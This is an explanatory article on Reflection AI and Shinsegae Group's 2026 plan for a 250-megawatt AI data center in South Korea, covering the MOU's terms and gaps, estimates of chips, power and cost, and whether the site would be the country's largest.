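# Reflection AI and Shinsegae Group's plan for South Korea's largest AI data center

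## What did Reflection AI and Shinsegae agree to build?

On March 16, 2026, the American startup Reflection AI and the South Korean retail conglomerate Shinsegae Group signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) in San Francisco. They intend to build a 250-megawatt AI data center in South Korea, equip it with Nvidia chips, and run Reflection's AI models there. Shinsegae presented the project in South Korea as the country's largest AI data center. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, attended the signing, which some Korean reports date to March 17 because of the time difference.

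Reflection develops AI models that others can download and run themselves. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, its founders in February 2024 were AI specialists including Misha Laskin, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the main developers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Shinsegae was part of Samsung Group until 1991 and now has businesses in hypermarkets, hotels, real estate, online retail and information technology. Its chairman, Chung Yong-jin, heads the businesses around E-mart, the group's listed hypermarket company.

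The two sides had known each other for only a few months. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI*, Laskin visited Chung in Florida in December 2025 to propose a partnership. They discussed AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a task with little human instruction, and how Shinsegae might use Reflection's agent system, which was still in development, in its main businesses. By March the plan had become much larger and more expensive.

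### Chips, megawatts and open weights

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Some train models, using thousands of chips for weeks or months to turn a huge collection of text and other data into a working system. Others run finished models to answer customers' questions or perform tasks for them. Many do both. Reflection and Shinsegae mostly describe a site for running models, since they want to sell AI services to Korean customers, but nothing in their announcements rules out training there. They call it an "AI factory", a fashionable term for an AI data center.

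The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for video games, which takes many simple calculations at once. Running large AI models takes similar work, because answering even a short question means multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU can split that multiplication into thousands of parts and do them at the same time. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs used to run large AI models.

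A megawatt is a million watts and measures power, the rate at which a site can draw electricity. An electric kettle draws about 2,000 watts, so 250 megawatts would run about 125,000 kettles at once. A site that drew 250 megawatts around the clock would use about 2.2 million megawatt-hours in a year (250 megawatts times 8,760 hours).

Developers often quote the size of an AI data center in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips of any kind it can run. The figure can refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole grid connection, which also powers the cooling and the rest of the building. According to BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* (2026), a data center completed in 2025 in Yongin, south of Seoul, has 64 megawatts for its computing equipment and a grid connection of 100 megawatts. Neither Reflection nor Shinsegae specified in its announcement which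 of these its figure of 250 megawatts refers to. If it is the grid connection, and the proportions are the same as in Yongin, the computing equipment would get 160 megawatts.

Reflection's models are to be "open-weight" models. An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough GPUs can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines without sending any data to the developer. Many other developers keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can only send in requests and receive answers. An open-weight model may still be only partly open, because the developer can keep the training data and training code private.

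Shinsegae stressed open weights to the Korean press. According to Digital Today, the company said that users can change the structure of an open-weight model for their own purposes and can more easily keep control of their data. The claim about data is sound to the extent that a hospital or ministry running a model on machines it controls does not have to hand its files to a foreign AI company. The claim about structure is a little generous, because most users leave the structure alone and adjust the weights by training the model further on their own material.

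### Who brings what

The partners announced the terms in a joint English-language press release, Reflection AI's *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026). Shinsegae also released its own account in Korea, which Korean newspapers followed closely. That account went further than the joint release in several respects, so it matters which of the two a claim comes from.

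In their joint release, the partners describe the MOU as an agreement to build a "sovereign AI cloud" for enterprises and public agencies across South Korea. A cloud is computing that customers rent over a network instead of owning the machines. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run and control on its own territory, although people disagree about how much control the word "sovereign" requires. The partners would sell the cloud service from the 250-megawatt data center.

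Reflection is to supply the chips, the models and what the partners call "full-stack engineering", which means fitting together all the layers of the system, from the hardware up to the applications. Shinsegae is to handle the building, land, electricity, permits and financing. Some of Shinsegae's work depends on the consent of others, such as a grid operator, a local government or a bank.

The release does not make clear which company will pay for the GPUs, the most expensive part of the project. Reflection does not make chips and will obtain them from Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026). If "providing" the chips means buying them, Reflection, a young company with $2 billion in new capital, takes on a very large bill. If it means arranging the purchase while Shinsegae's financing covers the cost, Shinsegae bears most of the financial risk.

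It is also unclear who would operate the site. *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that Reflection would design and operate the equipment inside, while The Asia Business Daily described the MOU as covering joint construction and operation. Both may be right, since Reflection could run the equipment while the two companies share the business. The partners' joint release does not assign operation of the site to either company.

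The companies say the work will proceed in phases, and Shinsegae explained in Korea that the partners will add power capacity step by step. The 250 megawatts are therefore the capacity of the finished site, and the first part to open could be much smaller. Neither company gave a size or date for any phase.

The joint release lists Korean companies and government agencies as customers, as does Shinsegae's own statement, according to MLex's *Reflection AI, Shinsegae partner to build large AI data center* (2026). These customers could rent computing power and AI models or order custom AI systems. The announcements don't name any customer or mention any orders. Shinsegae would also be a user. In *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No, 2026), a group official says the company intends to use AI at E-mart for deliveries and for analyzing how customers shop.

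### What the signatures commit them to

In an MOU, the parties state what they intend to do, often to show investors, officials and each other that they are serious. An MOU normally doesn't oblige them to carry out the project, so either can usually walk away with little legal consequence. Under a binding contract, if one side promises to deliver a building by a certain date and fails, the other can sue for damages. Some MOUs do contain individual binding clauses, for instance on confidentiality or on not negotiating with rivals. It is not clear from either announcement whether this one does.

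A joint venture, by contrast, is a company that two or more firms own together. They put money or other assets into it and share its profits and losses according to their stakes. The company can buy land, borrow, hire people and sign contracts in its own name. This matters for a data center because lenders, landowners and the electricity supplier all need to know who owes them what.

Reflection and Shinsegae plan to form a joint venture, according to Shinsegae's announcement in Korean, though their joint release doesn't mention it. *신세계, 미국 정부 AI 수출 1호..국내 최대 규모 AI 데이터 센터 건립* (최, 2026), which closely follows that announcement, reported that the partners would form the joint venture before the end of 2026 and that Shinsegae would then consult the relevant agencies and local governments about going ahead. Some reporters wrote as though the joint venture had already been agreed. Oladimeji, for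 example, described what each side would do "under the JV agreement", when the companies had only announced that they intended to make one. In early September the partners were still working on the joint venture and looking for a site, according to *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* (Lee, 2026), which used information supplied by Shinsegae.

### What the partners left open

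The announcements gave few details for a project of this size. The partners named no location more specific than South Korea, and they gave no price, ownership split for the joint venture, chip model or quantity, or dates for starting or finishing construction. They set a deadline only for forming the joint venture. BizHanKook judged at the time that the substance of the business would become clear only once the joint venture existed and the partners had worked out the site, power supply, licenses and financing. That is a fair reading, and those unsettled items include nearly everything Shinsegae is supposed to contribute.

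The gaps depend on one another. The partners can't make a firm application for a grid connection until they have a site, and lenders have little to lend against until there is a connection. The ownership shares will decide who has the final say on prices, customer priority and what happens if the partners fall out. The chip model affects the cost, the cooling and how many GPUs 250 megawatts can power. "Nvidia GPUs" covers many models, and Nvidia releases new generations often enough that a site built in phases could end up with more than one.

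The largest gap in the joint release was the price, which newspapers estimated. Digital Today put the expected investment at 10 trillion won or more. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported a deal worth several billion dollars. The two figures are compatible, since 10 trillion won is about $6.7 billion at the rate Korean papers were using that week, about 1,500 won to the dollar. These estimates can only be rough, because nobody had chosen a site or a chip at the time.

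The partners' claims about chip supply grew stronger from one statement to the next. Their joint release said that Nvidia's GPUs would power the data center. Shinsegae told the Korean press that it could plan on such a scale because the supply of GPUs was secure. 최 added that Nvidia's investment in Reflection meant the chips would arrive smoothly. Nvidia does have a reason to favor a company it has invested in, and this may prove to be an advantage. But Nvidia is not a party to the MOU, and the March announcements include no purchase contract, quantity or delivery date.

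Shinsegae described the site as South Korea's largest. The joint release does not include that claim, and The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win for global* (2026) qualifies it with "reportedly".

The joint release's claim that the US and South Korean governments support the agreement deserves the same caution. On the American side, Lutnick attended the signing and promised to help the project, but the partners named no Korean ministry or official and described no subsidy, permit or order from the Korean state.

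## What would a 250-megawatt AI data center contain, and what would it cost?

Reflection and Shinsegae have published neither a design nor a budget. But AI data centers with Nvidia chips are very similar, and Nvidia and its suppliers publish detailed information about the equipment, so the 250-megawatt figure is enough for a rough inventory. Other Korean companies have given costs for similar projects, which can be used to check the press estimates for this one.

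### From the grid to the chips

Electricity would arrive at high voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less of it on the way. Such a connection is difficult to get in South Korea. Transformers in an on-site substation would lower the voltage, and switchgear would divide the supply among the halls. If the grid failed, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply would take over almost instantly and keep the computers running until the backup generators started.

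A data center's operator normally owns this supporting machinery, while the servers, storage and network equipment belong to its tenants, according to 서 (2026) in *한국AI데이터센터산업의 현재와투자방향*, a presentation for the accounting firm Samil PwC. The partners divide their roles in roughly the same way, with Shinsegae acting like a landlord and Reflection like a tenant.

The electricity powers racks, which are metal cabinets full of computing equipment. Nvidia now sells a whole rack as one machine, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it lists as in full production. Each holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. It weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), according to Nvidia's technical description, and some 5,000 copper cables carry data between its GPUs fast enough for software to treat them as one very large GPU. The speed matters because the biggest AI models do not fit on one GPU. Engineers spread each model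 over many GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results for every word the model produces.

A site also needs racks without GPUs. In Nvidia's reference design for a group of 40 racks, 16 hold the 1,152 Rubin GPUs. The other 24 hold storage, network switches and other kinds of processor.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a design from an American server maker, provides 227 kilowatts of cooling for each rack, which matches the heat output of more than a hundred domestic fan heaters. Air cannot carry that much heat out of one cabinet, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on top of the chips, and a second loop of water takes the heat outside. Nvidia's racks accept coolant at 45°C, which can still cool the chips because they run hotter than that. Outdoor air in South Korea is cooler than 45°C even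 in summer, so fans and radiators can remove most of the heat, with little need for air-conditioning compressors, which use a lot of power.

Engineers measure the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.25, a site draws 125 watts for every 100 that reach the computers, and the other 25 go to cooling, electrical losses and lighting. Operators cannot sell the power used for cooling as computing. Korean operators have a particular reason to keep PUE low, according to 서, because grid capacity around Seoul is hard to get.

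### Counting the GPUs

If 250 megawatts is the grid connection and the site achieves a PUE of 1.25, which is plausible for a new liquid-cooled building, the computers get 200 megawatts. Racks from Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, also hold 72 GPUs and draw up to about 120 kilowatts, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. At 120 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts can run about 1,670 racks, or 120,000 GPUs. With Vera Rubin racks at 227 kilowatts, the same power runs about 880 racks, or 63,000 GPUs.

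If the partners mean 250 megawatts for the computers alone, each count rises by a quarter, and the site needs a power connection of more than 310 megawatts.

| Type of rack | 250 MW for the whole site | 250 MW for the computers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, 120 kW | 1,670 racks, 120,000 GPUs | 2,080 racks, 150,000 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin, 227 kW | 880 racks, 63,000 GPUs | 1,100 racks, 79,000 GPUs |

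These counts are on the high side because they assume GPU racks use all the electricity available for computing, leaving none for storage or networking. Supermicro's design allows five megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs and the equipment around them. Fifty such units would use 250 megawatts and contain 800 GPU racks with 57,600 GPUs in total.

Nvidia's figure for another Korean site implies about twice as many GPUs per megawatt. The internet company Naver plans a 200-megawatt AI data center in Sejong, which Nvidia says will have roughly 100,000 GPUs on the Vera Rubin platform. That is 2 kilowatts per GPU, against 4.3 in Supermicro's design. Nvidia may be counting each Rubin GPU as two, since it contains two large pieces of silicon and Nvidia originally called the NVL72 rack the NVL144. At Supermicro's ratio, 200 megawatts would run about 46,000 GPUs, or 92,000 pieces of silicon, which is close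 to Nvidia's figure. The mix of chips could also explain the difference, since Nvidia (2026) said the Sejong site would also use Blackwell systems, which need about half as much power per GPU.

Operators can also fit in more racks by budgeting less than the maximum power for each, on the assumption that the racks will rarely all peak at once. Nvidia claims this allows up to 30 percent more GPUs, which would raise Supermicro's 57,600 to about 75,000.

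The number of GPUs is a poor guide to how much computing the site could do. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that a Rubin GPU does about 3.5 times as much of the low-precision arithmetic common in AI as its predecessor, Blackwell. By that measure, 63,000 Rubin GPUs would match about 220,000 Blackwell GPUs, in the same building and on the same power.

Building in phases makes the choice of chip harder. Nvidia's next racks, due in 2027, could draw up to 600 kilowatts each, five times as much as a Blackwell rack. At around 50 volts, 600 kilowatts requires 12,000 amperes, which takes a lot of copper to carry. Nvidia and its suppliers are therefore preparing data centers that distribute direct current at 800 volts, where 750 amperes deliver the same power. If the partners design the first hall around today's racks, they may have to build the later ones quite differently.

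### A year's electricity

The yearly total of 2.2 million megawatt-hours, or 2.2 terawatt-hours, assumes that 250 megawatts covers the whole site. If it covers only the computers and the PUE is 1.25, the total is about 2.7 terawatt-hours. Actual use would be lower, since customers do not keep every chip busy all the time.

If the data center ran at full capacity all year, each 100-won increase in the price of a kilowatt-hour would add about 220 billion won, or nearly $150 million, to its annual electricity bill.

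Like Reflection and Shinsegae, SK Group, the conglomerate that owns the chipmaker SK hynix, leaves unclear whether its capacity figure covers only the computing load or the whole site. SK expects the first five gigawatts of its planned Korean data centers to use 50 terawatt-hours a year, according to *1,000 Trillion Won and 3 Million GPUs* (Yun, 2026), but five gigawatts running all year can use only 43.8. Either SK rounded up, or the five gigawatts are the computing load and the 50 terawatt-hours cover the whole site, which would imply a PUE of about 1.14.

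### What the cluster could do

Serving a model (running it for customers) requires memory first of all. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Each Vera Rubin rack in Supermicro's design has about 20,000 gigabytes of fast memory on its GPUs, so one rack can hold a very large model with ample room left for the context of many conversations.

A model's speed depends on how many of its parameters it uses at once. It produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. A model that uses 50 billion needs 100 billion operations per token, so a rack that performs up to 3.6 billion billion operations a second, Supermicro's figure, could in theory produce 36 million tokens a second.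 Real systems are much slower, largely because the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Even at one percent of the theoretical speed, 800 racks would produce about 290 million tokens a second. That is enough to give 2.9 million people or AI agents 100 tokens a second each at the same time, which is much faster than anyone reads.

Nvidia advertises up to ten times as much inference per watt from Vera Rubin as from Blackwell. If a Rubin GPU does 3.5 times the work on about 1.9 times the power, raw computing speed accounts for less than a twofold gain. The rest would have to come from faster memory, better connections between chips and improved software. A manufacturer's "up to" usually describes the model and settings that produce the best result, so a buyer planning a Korean cloud business would be unwise to count on a tenfold gain.

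Racks can serve different customers independently, but in a large training run thousands of GPUs each process a share of the text and exchange results before starting the next step. One slow connection can delay them all. Because the GPUs also start and pause together, the site's power demand can rise and fall within moments. Nvidia builds capacitors into its racks to absorb these swings and claims that they cut peak current by up to 25 percent.

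As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token of training text. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that Nvidia uses as an example in its Rubin datasheet, uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. Training a similar model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If 57,600 Rubin GPUs ran at a tenth of their top advertised speed, they would finish in a little over three hours. A run a hundred times as large would take about two weeks. The finished site could therefore train very large models, but the GPUs used for training would be unavailable to paying customers during the run.

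The partners probably do not plan to train Reflection's main models at the site. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported in June that Reflection was still training its models and was gaining access to Nvidia chips that SpaceX had bought, so the main training was happening elsewhere, long before any Korean site could open. The plan for South Korea sounds more modest. TechRepublic's *Nvidia-Backed Startup Plans Billion-Dollar AI Fortress in South Korea* described models trained at the site and tuned to the Korean language and culture. If Reflection starts from finished weights, such tuning needs only a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. Most of the 250 megawatts would then have to go toward serving models or renting out computing power.

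### Testing the price

The two price estimates from March are vague. Ramkumar's sources said several billion dollars, and the Korean press reported 10 trillion won or more. In November, 김 (2026) wrote of a 12-trillion-won bet by Chung on AI, content and hotels together in *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로…이마트 자금력이 시험대*. If that sum includes the whole data center, the data center must cost less than 12 trillion won.

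Naver's project in Sejong is the closest comparison. Naver (2026) put it at $10 billion for 200 megawatts, and at that rate 250 megawatts would cost $12.5 billion, or nearly 19 trillion won. The $10 billion is also a planned figure. The investment firm Brookfield is to provide up to $9 billion of it, but according to Nvidia's release it had signed only a nonbinding term sheet. Naver is expanding an existing data center, and Financial News (2026) described the computing infrastructure to be financed as GPUs and data center equipment, so a company building on an empty site might also have to pay for land and a building.

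Two broader Korean figures are similar. Yun puts the typical cost of a high-performance AI data center at about 70 trillion won per gigawatt. *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) describes a national plan with 1,000 trillion won of investment and 18.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about 54 trillion won per gigawatt, although the investment total is too round to be precise.

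Some Korean projects look far cheaper. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, announced a 427.3 billion won investment in a 60-megawatt site in Gumi, according to Telecompaper's *Samsung SDS begins construction of 60 MW AI data centre*. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) gives a reported cost of 15 trillion won for a campus by the conglomerate GS. The table assumes that this sum pays for only the first 1.2 gigawatts; if it covers all 2.4, the cost per gigawatt is half as much.

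| Basis | Trillion won per gigawatt | Trillion won for 250 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, Sejong | 75 | 18.8 |
| Typical cost given by Yun | 70 | 17.5 |
| National plan | 54 | 13.6 |
| GS, Donghae | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 7.1 | 1.8 |

(The Naver row uses 1,500 won to the dollar.)

The two low figures most likely cover the building with its power and cooling equipment, and leave most or all of the chips for someone else to buy, since cheaper land or construction could hardly explain a tenfold difference. If so, the building and its equipment would account for between a tenth and a quarter of the full price, and the computers for the rest. This split is only an inference from projects of uncertain scope. The building's share may well be toward the upper end, because racks that draw more than 200 kilowatts need heavier cabling and more elaborate cooling than most existing data centers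 have.

The 10 trillion won figure is therefore far too high for a building alone, so the estimate must include a large quantity of chips. It looks low for a complete 250-megawatt site, at between half and three-quarters of what the three upper rows suggest. "Several billion dollars" is too vague to test properly, but the same three rows give $9 billion to $12.5 billion, which is at or above the most that people would usually call "several billion."

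Much of the gap could close if 250 megawatts is the capacity of the grid connection. If only 160 megawatts reach the computers, as the proportions in Yongin would suggest, a price of 70 trillion won per gigawatt of computing load gives 11.2 trillion won. The estimate may also cover only the early phases, since 10 trillion won would pay for about 140 megawatts at the same rate. Or the joint venture might lease some of its chips instead of buying them, which would lower the initial investment and raise the running costs. Unless one of these explanations applies, 14 to 19 trillion won is a better estimate of the whole project's cost than the 10 trillion in the March reports.

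## Would it be the largest in South Korea?

Shinsegae claimed more than most headlines suggested. According to 최, the group said in its Korean announcement that the 250-megawatt site would be far larger than any other AI data center built or planned in the country. The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center* attributed the same claim to the group. The newspaper also reported that Shinsegae repeated the claim on April 17, when it announced a further agreement with Reflection on using AI in its shops and warehouses.

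The claim covers only AI data centers, so a bigger data center for ordinary websites and storage would not contradict it. Size here means power capacity. The claim also includes planned sites, which makes it hard to defend, because companies often announce large data centers long before they have the land or the money.

### The claim in March 2026

No AI data center then running in South Korea came close to the 250 megawatts Shinsegae planned. One of the larger ones, in Yongin, had 64 megawatts for its computers. SK Group and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a site in the southeastern city of Ulsan that was to start at 100 megawatts and expand later. Shinsegae's plan was two and a half times that starting capacity. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog had already described the Ulsan project as the country's largest in *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center*.

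Shinsegae's project compares less favorably with other plans. BizHanKook pointed out within days that Naver intended to expand Gak Sejong, its data center in Sejong, to 270 megawatts in phases. Shinsegae could fairly reply that Gak Sejong is a general data center. Naver and Nvidia agreed on an AI factory there only in June, according to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026).

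That reply does not hold for SGC Energy, a Korean energy company. W.Media's *SGC Energy to build 300 MW AI data center in South Korea* (2026) reported the company's plan for a site in Gunsan, on the west coast, more than five weeks before Shinsegae signed its MOU. The telecoms company KT and the brokerage Mirae Asset Securities sent executives to the partnership ceremony. SGC had a plot of nearly 115,000 square meters in an industrial complex and planned to open a first 40-megawatt phase in early 2028.

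The strongest argument for Shinsegae's claim is that its 250 megawatts and SGC's 300 megawatts may measure different things. The Hanam data center, near Seoul, has a total capacity of 40 megawatts but only 25.44 megawatts for its computers, according to Macquarie Korea Infrastructure Fund's *Hanam Data Center*. That is 64 percent, the same proportion as in Yongin. If Shinsegae's figure covered only the computers, its site would need a grid connection of about 390 megawatts at that proportion. It would then be larger than SGC's site if SGC's figure referred to the grid connection. If instead Shinsegae's figure referred to the connection and SGC's to the computers, SGC's site would be nearly twice as large as Shinsegae's. Shinsegae has published nothing to support the first interpretation.

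The claim is false on either definition because a much larger project is planned in South Jeolla Province, in the far southwest. KED Global reported that the investor group behind it, Stock Farm Road, planned to invest $10 billion at first and up to $35 billion over the long term, with completion by 2028. The group's founders include Brian Koo, a grandson of LG's founder. According to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in South Korea*, the group signed a $35 billion agreement in February 2025 with the province and Haenam County, where the planned site, Fir Hills, is located.

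The budget gives a rough idea of the size. At 1,500 won to the dollar, $35 billion is 52.5 trillion won. If that includes the chips, it would pay for 750 megawatts at Yun's typical cost of 70 trillion won per gigawatt. If it covers only buildings, power and cooling, it would pay for more than four gigawatts at the 12.5 trillion won per gigawatt of GS's project. Both capacities are at least three times Shinsegae's figure.

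South Jeolla also has a government-backed project, the National AI Computing Center, but it is much smaller. A consortium that includes Samsung SDS plans to spend 2.5 trillion won on it and install 15,000 AI chips by 2028, according to Edaily. (The English text has "wafers", which must be a mistake, since one wafer yields many chips.) In recent Nvidia racks, 15,000 GPUs would draw 25 to 65 megawatts.

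Shinsegae's claim, as worded, was wrong when the company made it. Any test that excluded Fir Hills as too speculative would probably also exclude Shinsegae's own plan, which had no site, published price or joint venture. The plan was larger than any AI data center then running in South Korea, and BizHanKook's milder claim that it was one of the largest AI data centers recently announced was correct.

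### GS and Naver overtake it

Even the milder verdict soon needed qualifying, because at the end of June the South Korean government presented an 18.4-gigawatt national plan as part of three "megaprojects". The government wants to carry out the plan with private companies by 2035. Shinsegae's 250 megawatts would be 1.4 percent of that capacity. In late July, *글로벌 투자 늘리는 신세계그룹···국내유통업 뛰어넘는다* (조, 2026) still described the Shinsegae project as the country's largest.

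GS, whose businesses include energy, construction and retail, is building the largest of the new projects that have reached construction. On November 28, 2026, with President Lee Jae Myung attending, it broke ground in Donghae, on the east coast, on the first 1.2 gigawatts of a planned 2.4 gigawatts. According to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026), the president's office said the site would become "Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility", but the newspaper itself described it only as one of the largest.

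GS set up a company for the business, GS AI Infrastructure, on June 11, signed an agreement with the province and the city in July, and had a building permit for the first part in October. Shinsegae and Reflection were still looking for a site in early September, nearly six months after signing their MOU.

*GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (장, 2026) reports that GS will put 700 megawatts on about 80,000 pyeong (264,000 square meters) of an industrial complex and another 500 megawatts on additional land. GS expects to finish the first 100 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the first phase by 2029. An underground line will bring power from a nearby substation, and GS rerouted it around a local market after hearing from residents.

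GS's cost figures also help estimate the price of Shinsegae's project. The 15 trillion won covers only GS's first phase and excludes GPUs. Both phases would cost 30 trillion won without GPUs and up to 120 trillion with GPUs and memory. At 120 trillion, the buildings and their equipment would account for a quarter of the total, which is at the upper end of the range inferred earlier from other Korean projects. That total comes to 50 trillion won per gigawatt. At the same rate, Shinsegae's 250 megawatts would cost 12.5 trillion won.

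The 2.4-gigawatt plan is still far from certain. Voltgrid News reported that only the first 100 megawatts had building and power permits, and that nobody had named a tenant, a GPU supplier or a financing partner. In June, according to Edaily, GS planned to complete 1.2 gigawatts by 2028 and all 2.4 by 2029, but by the groundbreaking both dates had slipped by a year.

Naver's planned project is also now larger than Shinsegae's. Telecompaper's *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW* reported that the partners had raised the AI factory's planned capacity from 55 megawatts to 200. The 200 megawatts are the first phase of a one-gigawatt project, according to Nam (2026), in *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business*. Naver expects to have 55 megawatts in 2027 and 200 in 2028. In October, when lenders were still cautious about the financing,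 Choi (2026), in *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders*, called the Sejong site "one of South Korea's largest AI data centers", a more careful claim than Shinsegae's for a site of nearly the same size.

### Comparing the projects

Most of the projects that have opened or started construction are far smaller. Hyosung, an industrial group, and its Singaporean partner STT GDC opened a 30-megawatt data center in Seoul in June (Lee, 2026, *Hyosung launches hyperscale AI data center in Seoul*). Samsung SDS began building a 60-megawatt site in Gumi in November and could later double its capacity (Nam, 2026, *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*). The Ulsan site is also under construction; President Lee visited it a week before the Donghae ceremony, according to the news site iNews24.

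| Owner | Place | Planned power | Stage | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS | Donghae | 2,400 MW | First phase under construction; permits for 100 MW | 100 MW in 2028, 1,200 MW in 2029, the rest in 2030 |
| Naver | Sejong (first phase) | 1,000 MW | Planned; financing unfinished in October | 55 MW in 2027, 200 MW in 2028 |
| Stock Farm Road | Haenam | At least 750 MW (inferred from the budget) | Agreement signed in 2025 | 2028, under the original plan |
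| SGC Energy | Gunsan | 300 MW | Announced in February 2026 | 40 MW in early 2028 |
| Shinsegae and Reflection | Not announced | 250 MW | MOU | Not announced |
| SK and Amazon Web Services | Ulsan | 100 MW at first | Under construction | – |
| Samsung SDS | Gumi | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | Under construction | End of 2028 |
| Samsung SDS and partners | Haenam | 25–65 MW (inferred from 15,000 chips) | Project company formed | 2028 |
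| Hyosung and STT GDC | Seoul | 30 MW | Operating | Opened June 2026 |

Some of the megawatts in the table are far more certain than others. Announcing capacity costs a company almost nothing. Contracted capacity has a customer. For example, kt cloud took all 60 megawatts of a data center in Ansan, near Seoul, according to Voltgrid News. Once construction starts, the owner is spending money, though perhaps only on part of the site. GS broke ground on a 1.2-gigawatt phase with permits for one-twelfth of that capacity. Hyosung's 30 megawatts are the smallest stated capacity in the table, but the only capacity that customers can already use.

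Most of the large projects also start small. GS plans to open 100 megawatts first, Naver 55 and SGC 40. The first phase of Shinsegae's site might be no larger than the sites in Ulsan or Gumi.

Owners also measure capacity in different ways. GS AI Infrastructure describes its figures as planning values and does not say whether they refer to the grid connection or the computing load. If GS's figures refer to the grid connection and Shinsegae's to the computing load, the gap is smaller than the table suggests, though GS's full plan would still be about six times as large as Shinsegae's.

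Other measures can change the ranking. The Ulsan plan calls for 60,000 GPUs on 100 megawatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts each, which matches the power per GPU in a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Shinsegae's site would hold roughly the same number of GPUs on 250 megawatts, but they would be the newer Vera Rubin chips, which use more power and do far more work. After winning the contract to build and run the Yongin data center, LG (2022) called it the country's largest by floor area, at 99,070 square meters.

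Demand for the planned capacity is also uncertain. An analysis reported in *550조 쏟아붓는 AI 데이터센터, 고객은 어디에?* (김, 2026) found that the government and companies had announced about 20 gigawatts of AI data centers, but only a little over 12 percent of that, or about 2.4 gigawatts, belonged to projects with specific, confirmed demand. Some of the sites above Shinsegae's in the table may therefore shrink or never open. But Shinsegae and Reflection have not named a customer either, so a shortage of demand would threaten their project as well.

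As of December 2026, Shinsegae's project is not the largest planned in South Korea, and it is not under construction. If all 250 megawatts were running today, it would be the country's largest operating AI data center, but a larger one may be running by the time it opens. GS expects to take about a year and a half to build its first 100 megawatts, and Samsung SDS about two years to build 60. Shinsegae and Reflection, who had no site in September, are unlikely to have 250 megawatts running before 2029, when GS expects to have 1,200. They could still open the largest site if GS and Naver fall well behind schedule or find too few customers for the capacity they plan to build.

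## Who is Reflection AI, and can it supply the models?

Reflection is supposed to supply the AI models, but it had not released any when it signed the MOU in March 2026. Eight days earlier, Turing Post (2026), an AI industry newsletter, had found no models or datasets on Reflection's page on Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish open weights. Reflection's first model, Beam, came out in October.

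### From coding agents to open weights

Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, and Antonoglou, its chief technology officer, met at Google DeepMind while working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Antonoglou had joined DeepMind in 2012 as one of its first engineers and worked on AlphaGo and its successors, AlphaZero and MuZero. He later led Gemini's post-training, which teaches a model that can only continue text to follow instructions. Laskin led the work on reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training.

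Both specialize in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. They founded Reflection in early 2024 to apply the method to agents, and said almost nothing in public for a year. In March 2025, having raised $130 million in two rounds, they announced that they would build a system that could write software on its own. Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the code works.

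Their first product, Asimov, did a narrower job. Launched in July 2025, it read a company's code, design documents and team discussions to help engineers understand their own systems, according to *RL for Autonomous Coding* (Chowdhery, 2025). The forecasting firm FutureSearch says it ran on third-party technology. When Turing Post tried to join the waiting list in March 2026, the link led to an old blog post.

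Reflection changed its pitch in October 2025, when it raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation and promised open models for everyone. Antonoglou told Turing Post that advanced reinforcement learning needs a powerful model to start from. He said Western developers had not published a good enough one and Meta's Llama 4 had been a disappointment, so Reflection would have to build one. The technical argument is reasonable, but the plan committed a company of about 60 people to one of the most expensive kinds of AI development, against much richer rivals that were already releasing models.

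Nvidia invested about $800 million in that round, according to the news aggregator Particle News, which also lists Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as investors. At an $8 billion valuation, Nvidia would have received about 10 percent of the company.

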